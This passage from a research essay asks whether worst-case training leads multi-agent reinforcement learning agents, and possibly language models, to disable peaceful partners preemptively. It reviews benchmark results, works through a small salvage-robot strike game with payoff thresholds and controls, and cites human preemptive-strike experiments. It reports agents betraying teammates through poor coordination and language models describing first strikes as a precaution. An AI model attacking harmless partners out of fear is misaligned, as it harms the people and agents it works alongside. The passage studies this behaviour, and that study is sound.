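MIR3 also adds little training time. In StarCraft, it added 11% to MADDPG's training time, while M3DDPG added 46%. BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary MAPPO, and EIR-MAPPO took 2.1 to 3.5 times as long.

### What a fully cooperative team pays

On these benchmarks, teams with no hostile ally lost almost no reward by using the best methods. BATPAL and MIR3 matched undefended teams, and EIR-MAPPO did clearly worse in only one game. But Kim and colleagues' M3PPO won about a third fewer games than MAPPO, although it faced more varied opponents.

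Worst-case training would appear to harm cooperation more if researchers hadn't limited how pessimistic the agents were. Both Li, Guo and colleagues and the MIR3 researchers found that M3DDPG couldn't learn these cooperative tasks with a large perturbation budget. They therefore gave it the largest budget that still allowed cooperation, so its clean scores show only the effect of limited pessimism. The StarCraft tasks can also hide a loss, because a team strong enough to win almost every battle can waste some effort and still win. Undefended MAPPO won 96% to 100% of its battles in Kazari and Dán's main tests.

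Spare capacity also helps when a team ignores a good ally by mistake. Li, Guo and colleagues added a fourth marine to a battle of three against three so that the team could still win after losing one member to an adversary, and such a team can also win without the ally it ignores. In a kitchen where each cook depends on the other, the same mistake would keep them from making the soup.

Above all, every clean score comes from agents that trained together. The belief network learned to recognize cooperative behavior from those same teammates, so it should identify them easily. None of these experiments pairs a belief-based agent with a harmless ally from a separate training run, the situation in which the robot with the loose joint had trouble. A clean score with familiar teammates is therefore close to a best case for a method that depends on judging whether an ally is hostile.

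### What happened to the allies

None of these papers reports an agent attacking or disabling an ally because it suspected hostility. Agents had little opportunity to do so in the two main environments that Li, Guo and colleagues used. StarCraft units in this benchmark can't attack their own side. In foraging, agents can normally block each other or collide and get stuck for the rest of the game, but the researchers turned collisions off so that the adversary couldn't physically interfere with its teammates. This also removed the cooperative agents' most obvious way to harm an ally.

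The reported problem is mostly poor coordination. In one battle, an adversary walked away from the fighting and two M3DDPG agents followed it, leaving a single teammate to face three enemies. In another, an adversary advanced toward two damaged EAR-MAPPO agents, which acted as if help had arrived and fell back, exposing a weaker ally that the enemy then killed. In both cases, the agents endangered a loyal teammate by trusting a hostile one. EIR-MAPPO agents instead concentrated their fire, and a healthy unit moved forward to shield damaged ones.

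In the MIR3 experiments, ten simulated robots had learned to gather in one place, and one of them, controlled by an adversary, ran away. MADDPG robots gathered and waited for it indefinitely, while MIR3 robots chased it. The task rewards the robots for being close together, so the chase isn't necessarily aggressive. They would have the same reason to go after a harmless robot that had lost its way. When the researchers moved the policies to real robots, the MIR3 robots gathered without a chase and earned 14.29% more reward than the best competing method.

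Mguni and colleagues come closest to measuring harm directly. In Traffic Junction, where agents must cross intersections without hitting each other, they measured the share of games with a collision, and MARTA reduced it. But this measure doesn't distinguish collisions caused by the faulty agent from those caused by an agent reacting to it.

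## Experiments that would show whether worst-case training causes preemptive hostility

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to directly test whether worst-case training makes agents attack peaceful partners. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) comes closest, with a simulation of two civilizations in space. Each grows more powerful over time, and the stronger one can destroy the weaker one if it is within reach. A destroyed civilization loses 1 point. In the runs most informative about fear, a civilization loses 0.1 points for attacking, so neither side gains by destroying a harmless neighbor.

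The stronger civilization never attacked when it knew that its rival also faced a penalty for attacking and chose its actions rationally. When it thought there was only a 50% chance that the rival faced this penalty, and was nearly sure that the rival would overtake it, it attacked in 14% to 23% of runs. These rates are very uncertain, with confidence intervals extending almost 25 percentage points either way. A simpler planner that expected its rival to act at random also attacked, and did so more often the surer it was that the rival would overtake it.

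These civilizations maximize their expected return given their beliefs, not their worst-case return, so fear can produce first strikes without worst-case training. An experiment therefore has to show that worst-case training produces more first strikes than ordinary training does in the same game.

### A shared task with an off switch

A longer version of the salvage-robot game would be enough for a first experiment. Two robots share a site for ten rounds. In each round the agent under test moves first and its partner second, and each either works or strikes. If both work, each earns 2 points. A robot that strikes loses 2 points, cannot work that round and disables the other robot for the rest of the game. The disabled robot loses 10 points, earns nothing more and cannot help or strike back. The remaining robot works alone for 1 point a round.

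Two peaceful robots earn 20 points each. If one robot strikes in the first round while the other works, the striker finishes with 7 points (9 from working alone, minus 2 for the strike) and its partner finishes with −10.

Turn-taking makes the results easier to interpret. The robots can't strike at the same moment, and a disabled robot never acts again, so within a single game every strike by the agent hits a partner that has not attacked it. Two ordinary return-maximizers also have no reason to strike. In the last round, working gains 2 points and striking loses 2, so both work. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

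The main measure is the first-strike rate, the share of games in which the agent disables a partner that has done nothing hostile. The experimenter should also record how much the partner and the agent each lose compared with a game in which the agent works throughout. A strike on the first turn reduces a peaceful partner's score by 30 points and the agent's by 13. Since the networks output a probability for each action, the experimenter can read the chance of a strike on every turn directly instead of waiting for rare strikes.

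Each trained agent should meet four kinds of partner:

- a peaceful partner with no cutter
- a peaceful partner with a working cutter
- a partner that works until the agent strikes it, and retaliates in a later game
- a hostile partner that strikes on its first turn

Testing with the hostile partner shows whether the agent has learned any defense. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar range of partners. Its trained agents defected against a partner that always defected, and earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with one that always cooperated. Testing with only one of these partners would not have shown that the agents adapted to their partner's behavior.

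### What each training method should produce

The game is small enough to solve exactly, so before training an agent, the experimenter can calculate what a fully trained one would do. The table gives the share of games in which such an agent would strike a peaceful partner that has a working cutter.

| Training method | Games with a first strike |
|---|---|
| Self-play | None |
| Best response to a mix of partners | None if fewer than 43% are hostile, otherwise all |
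| Unrestricted worst case | All |
| Worst case with a budget of ε per turn | None below ε = 8.3%, all above |
| KL-limited worst case, where the real partner strikes on 1% of its turns | None below τ = 0.2, all above |
| Worst case over rational partners | All, or none if both robots receive the agent's score |
| Minimax regret | 67%, mostly on the first turn |
| Belief about the partner's type | 5%, or 30% with a clumsy partner |

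With a budget, the adversary can make an otherwise peaceful partner strike with probability up to ε on each turn. If $V_n$ is the return that an agent can count on by working when *n* rounds remain, then

$$V_n=(1-\varepsilon)(2+V_{n-1})-10\,\varepsilon,\qquad V_0=0.$$

Over ten rounds, this falls to 7, the return from an immediate strike, when ε is about 8.3%. If the designer instead draws a partner once per game and hostile partners strike immediately, the return from working is 20 − 30*h*, where *h* is the share of hostile partners, and the threshold for *h* is 43%. The KL-limited row uses Qu and colleagues' objective without its bonus for random play.

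Striking at once has a regret of 13 points with a peaceful partner, while working has a regret of 17 with a partner that was about to strike. Partners that wait before striking also affect the calculation. The minimax-regret policy, which minimizes the largest regret, strikes on its first turn in 54% of games and spreads the other strikes over later rounds.

The result in the rational-partner row depends on how strictly the designer requires the partner to be rational. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* states this requirement in terms of best responses. If the agent strikes on its first turn, its partner never moves, so any partner policy counts as a best response to that agent. The designer would therefore have to require sensible play on every turn, including turns that the game rarely reaches. With that change, a partner that shares the agent's score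 never has a reason to strike, and the worst-case agent should leave it alone.

The last row assumes that 10% of training partners are hostile, and that these work for one round before striking in the next. With the arm-swing rates from the earlier salvage example, one swing in the first round is enough to justify a strike by the agent. The agent therefore attacks every peaceful partner that swings an arm in that round, which is 5% of ordinary ones and 30% of those with a loose joint.

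Results from real training may differ from these predictions for reasons unrelated to the objective. A new network that picks between two actions at random strikes on half its turns, far above the 8.3% at which striking becomes the better response. Two ordinary agents that begin this way could both learn to strike first and never learn that a peaceful game yields more reward. The experimenter should therefore start the networks with a low strike probability, such as 1%, and repeat some runs from 50%. If self-play agents strike only in the runs that start at 50%, they learned to do so because their partners struck often while still exploring.

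### Separating fear from greed and ignorance

The payoffs already rule out greed as a motive for a well-trained agent, because an agent that strikes a partner that would have kept working loses *n* + 3 points when *n* rounds remain. To check that the measurements can detect greed, the experimenter can run a version where a robot working alone earns 3 points a round. Striking on the first turn then earns 25 points instead of 20. Agents from every training method should learn to strike, and they should strike partners without cutters as readily as partners with them.

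Ignorance is harder to rule out, because an agent that always strikes on its first turn never sees what a peaceful partner would have done. Villin and colleagues' defecting agent may have lacked that experience. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a related effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without a worst-case objective. Agents that trained with a varied pool of partners learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against one other learner defected against each other.

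One check is to compare the agent's strike rate before and after training. If the rate stays near where it started, whether that was 1% or 50%, training has taught the agent little about whether to strike. The experimenter could also restore some experience by reserving 10% of training games for peaceful partners and, in a share of all games, forcing the agent to work for the first round so that it sees how different partners respond.

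Practicing with peaceful partners in 10% of games should not remove a strike that the worst-case objective favors. If the adversary controls the other 90% and always strikes immediately, working earns an average of −7 and striking still earns 7. Working becomes the better choice only when partners are peaceful in more than 57% of games. If the agent stops striking after 10% practice, its strikes were therefore probably due to ignorance; if it keeps striking, there must be another explanation.

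To test whether the agent attacks because its partner could harm it, the experimenter removes the partner's cutter. Retraining the agent with unarmed partners is the cleanest version, but it compares two different networks. A second version trains one network with both armed and unarmed partners, using a marker to show which kind is present. If the threat of harm causes the attacks, the network should attack armed partners and work with unarmed ones. A meaningless marker, such as the color of the partner's paint, would show whether the agent reacts to any visible difference.

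Another test leaves the threat in place but lets the agent give up points for a shield that blocks every strike. If the shield takes 0.5 points a round, an agent that uses it every round is sure of 15 points, more than the 7 from striking. A worst-case agent should then shield itself and keep working with its partner. It should strike only if the shield takes more than 1.3 points a round. An agent that keeps striking when the shield takes well under that either hasn't learned to use it or has some motive other than its own safety.

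### Results for and against

Varying the budget would test the hypothesis most strictly, because the predicted change in behavior is abrupt and the experimenter can move the point where it occurs. At 4% per turn, an agent can count on 12.7 points by working, compared with 7 from striking. At 12%, it can count on only 3.4 by working. The hypothesis therefore predicts that agents trained at 4% will leave peaceful partners alone and agents trained at 12% will strike them. Budgets close to 8.3% would be less informative, because working and striking are worth nearly the same there and small errors in training could lead an agent to choose either.

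The threshold should fall as the damage rises, from about 20% per turn if a disabled robot loses only its future earnings to 3.7% if it also loses 30 points. An agent trained with a 6% budget should therefore work with its partner when the damage is 10 points and strike when it is 30, a shift we would not expect if greed or ignorance caused the strikes.

The case for the hypothesis would be strong if strikes on peaceful partners were more frequent than under ordinary training, began near the calculated budgets, stopped when the partner had no cutter, and continued after practice with peaceful partners. The strikes should also leave the agent with less reward than working with those partners would. If striking earned it more, there would be a mistake in the payoffs.

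It would count against the hypothesis if agents trained by self-play struck just as often, or if agents struck unarmed partners as often as armed ones. If agents stayed peaceful well above the threshold, the experimenter would need to look at their games with hostile partners. An agent that lets hostile partners disable it has not learned its training objective, so its restraint is not evidence about what that objective rewards. An agent that strikes hostile partners but spares peaceful ones must have found some difference between them, which the experimenter should try to remove.

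A positive result in this game would only confirm that an algorithm finds the exact solution, which already implies that an unrestricted worst-case agent strikes. We do not yet know whether algorithms find the worst-case solution in games where an agent must discover by itself that its partner is dangerous and how to disable it. Testing that requires larger environments, but the small game comes first because it shows whether the measurements and controls work.

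### Learning from experiments with people

Psychologists have already used much of this design. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each of two players 1,500 yen and a button. A player who pressed first paid 100 yen, reduced the other player's total by 1,000 yen and removed that player's ability to press. Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes the purpose of such a press as destroying a potential enemy's power to attack. Pressing dropped sharply when the other player had no button, which is the human version of removing the cutter.

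Pressing the button left the attacker with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500, so players had no reason to attack out of greed. They could still have attacked out of spite, because a successful attack put them 900 yen ahead of the other player. Mifune and colleagues tested for this in their follow-up by asking players how satisfied they would be with each outcome. Of the 34 who pressed, 17 preferred the outcome where nobody pressed, 12 were indifferent and only 5 preferred a successful attack. Those who pressed also reported more worry beforehand that the other player would press first, averaging 5.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.72 for the rest.

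An experimenter could train a spiteful agent for comparison by setting its reward to its own score minus its partner's. Like a greedy agent, the spiteful agent should attack partners that have no cutter.

Two details of the follow-up are worth copying. The button stayed active for ten seconds even after the other player had pressed, so the researchers could record what slower players wanted to do. A network's strike probabilities would similarly show what the agent would have done in games that a hostile partner ended early. The instructions also avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This would matter if the agents were language models, which may have learned associations with those words from their training text.

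The original experiment and the follow-up differed in more than the amount of damage. In the follow-up, men attacked more often than women (30% against 5%), a gap not seen in the original. Mifune and colleagues therefore suggested varying the damage within a single experiment. This is easy with agents, because the experimenter can retrain them from the same starting weights and change only the damage.

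### When the partner hits back

A disabled robot can't retaliate within a game, so the third kind of partner needs a match of several games. Suppose the robots play five, with repairs in between, and alternate who moves first. The partner works unless the agent struck it in the previous game, in which case it strikes back on its first turn and then returns to working.

An agent that attacks whenever it can earns 7 points in the first game. In the second game, the partner moves first and retaliates, and the agent loses 10 points. The third and fourth games repeat the first two, and the agent attacks again in the fifth. It finishes the match with 1 point, whereas working in every game would have earned it 100.

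The partner in this match would never have struck an agent that left it alone. Even after the first exchange, an agent that worked from the third game on would have earned 60 more points. But the record makes the partner look dangerous, because it had only two turns in five games and struck on both. A designer who estimated the partner's hostility from these turns would get a strike rate of 100%, conclude that the agent's caution was justified and retrain the agent with an even larger budget.

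The experimenter can avoid this mistake by counting only strikes that come before the partner's first hostile act in the whole match. The example has one such strike, in the first game. The experimenter can also replay the match with an agent that always works. If the partner then stays peaceful, its earlier attacks were a response to the original agent. Motive alone would not separate the agent's first strike from its later ones. *What Makes People Go to War?*, an experiment with people by Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, links defensive intentions to both retaliation and preemptive attacks.

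Retaliation can also begin without an attack, when two cooperative agents disagree about what cooperation requires. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a game where two players collect coins. Coins that both players must step on together bring the highest total reward but favor one player. Other coins go to a single player. For an agent that aims for equality, the disadvantaged player should sometimes take a single-player coin, while for an agent that aims for the highest total, both players should keep to the shared coins.

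Stastny and colleagues' agents follow a version of tit-for-tat in which they cooperate by their own standard and switch to a punishing policy when they detect a departure from it. In the coin game, an agent punished some of its partner's moves as defection, although the partner was following its own impartial standard. If the punished agent had trained for the worst case, this punishment would be the kind of attack it had prepared for.

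Some test partners should retaliate by mistake, for instance when they misread an arm swing as an attempted strike. An agent trained for the worst case and such a partner could start a fight that neither would have started with a different partner. To find out which is responsible, the experimenter would pair each of them with a partner that always works on the task.

Stastny and colleagues reduced mistaken punishment by giving agents several standards of fairness. An agent punishes its partner only if the partner's behavior fits neither the agent's own standard nor any other it accepts. This raised scores between separately trained agents when their lists of acceptable standards overlapped. However, a partner that accepts only its own preferred standard can pull a flexible agent toward that standard.

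Milder punishment might also keep a fearful agent from provoking retaliation severe enough to confirm its fear. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, train agents to punish more severe defections more harshly, partly because punishing also lowers the punisher's own reward. In the salvage game, a partner could impose a small fine after a first offense instead of disabling the agent. Comparing partners that fine with partners that disable would show whether only severe punishment keeps a fearful agent fearful or whether any punishment is enough.

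### Larger games with harmful actions

The game Gathering lets agents temporarily remove a teammate, which many of the environments in earlier experiments did not. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two players collect apples on a grid and can tag each other with a beam. A player tagged twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. Tagging earns no direct reward, but removing the other player leaves the attacker alone with the apples. Agents learned to tag more when apples were scarce.

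That makes greed the obvious motive. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) summarizes the 2017 experiments as showing that independent learners defect even when mutual cooperation would pay more. To study fear, an experimenter would have to change the rewards. Each player could have apples of its own color that only it can collect, and the two could share a crop that they can only harvest together. Removing the partner would then reduce the attacker's own rewards. A player hit by the beam should also lose points, so that players have a reason to fear being attacked.

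Gathering is a harder test than the salvage game because an agent has to learn to aim its beam, and a missed shot may be an attack, exploration or an accident. The experimenter could count a tag as harmful only when it removes the other player, and record misses separately. Turning off the partner's beam would control for fear. The baseline would be an agent trained without a worst-case objective.

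The Melting Pot collection contains several games with beams that temporarily remove other players. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) credits it with bringing mixed-motive evaluation to multi-agent reinforcement learning, and notes that later work has extended this to language-model agents. Melting Pot's testing procedure also suits this experiment, because designers may train however they like in the game itself, but the test partners stay hidden until the policy is frozen. An agent therefore can't learn to spare the particular partners used to test it. The ready-made partners would not be enough, though, because the experiment needs pairs that behave identically and differ only in whether their beam works.

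Computer security is a more practical setting, but its connection to hostility is weaker. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, trained programs to defend a simulated network against ransomware. A defender can reset a computer to a clean state, which interrupts the people using it. They found that optimizing against a worst-case attacker led to worse policies. The simulation also produces false alarms, which surveys put at 20% to 32% of alerts in practice. An experimenter could run the trained defenders on a network with no attacker and count how many healthy computers they reset. The count would measure unnecessary damage, but the defender has no reason to fear the users it disrupts, so this is closer to conservatism than to a first strike on a partner.

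Language models could play the salvage game directly. In Chupilkin's game of attacking or waiting, the models wrote private reasons for their choices, and some described an attack as a precaution. Nearly all the attacks in the basic version came in the first period, before either side had done anything. Changing his game to rank mutual peace above a successful attack on a peaceful opponent would remove the incentive to attack for gain but keep the incentive to attack as a precaution.

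The written reasons would be useful extra evidence, but a model's explanation may not match what caused its choice, so the experiment would still need opponents that can't attack. Chupilkin also did not train his models for the worst case. Qu and colleagues have trained small language models against KL-limited adversaries on math problems, and an experiment could apply the same procedure to this game and compare the results with those of an ordinary training run.

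### How many agents and partners

An experiment can be small even if it includes many games. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) reports a study of 96,000 games in which two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four methods and tested every agent with fifteen partners from each of four families, playing twice from each of twenty starting positions.

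Games that share an agent or a partner are not independent, so the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling whole agents and whole partners. With one of the methods, agents scored 19.9 points lower with partners made in other ways than with partners made in the same way as their training partners. The uncertainty interval ran from a loss of 51.1 points to a gain of 5.5. Even with thousands of games per pairing, the researchers could not tell whether the drop was real, because they had only ten agents and a limited set of partners.

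First strikes would be even more uneven. Above the threshold, a training run will often produce an agent that either almost always strikes or almost never does. An average strike rate of 30% could then mean that three agents in ten attack everyone. *Same Method, Different Task* recommends judging simulated societies by their mix of types, such as conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers, and the same approach would work here. The experimenter should report each run separately and compare runs that began from the same random seed.

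Ten runs are too few to rule out occasional hostility. If none of ten agents strikes, up to 26% of such training runs could still produce one that does, at 95% confidence. With thirty runs, the limit is 9.5%. Thirty runs are practical in the salvage game, which a small network should learn quickly, but may take too much compute in Melting Pot.

The peaceful partners also need variety. In the landing study, the two of the four methods that train agents with populations of other learners lost 34.9 and 47.6 points when the partners came from unfamiliar families. Partners in one of the families had humanlike reaction delays and limited perception. They differed from one another far more than partners in the other families did, and every method scored worst with them.

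Slow, inconsistent partners like these would be particularly useful for testing belief-based agents, which may mistake clumsiness for hostility. An experimenter could build several families of peaceful partners, using scripts, self-play, varied populations and delayed reactions, give them all working cutters, and train the agent with only some of the families. If the agent strikes only unfamiliar partners, the experimenter would then disarm those partners without changing their odd habits.
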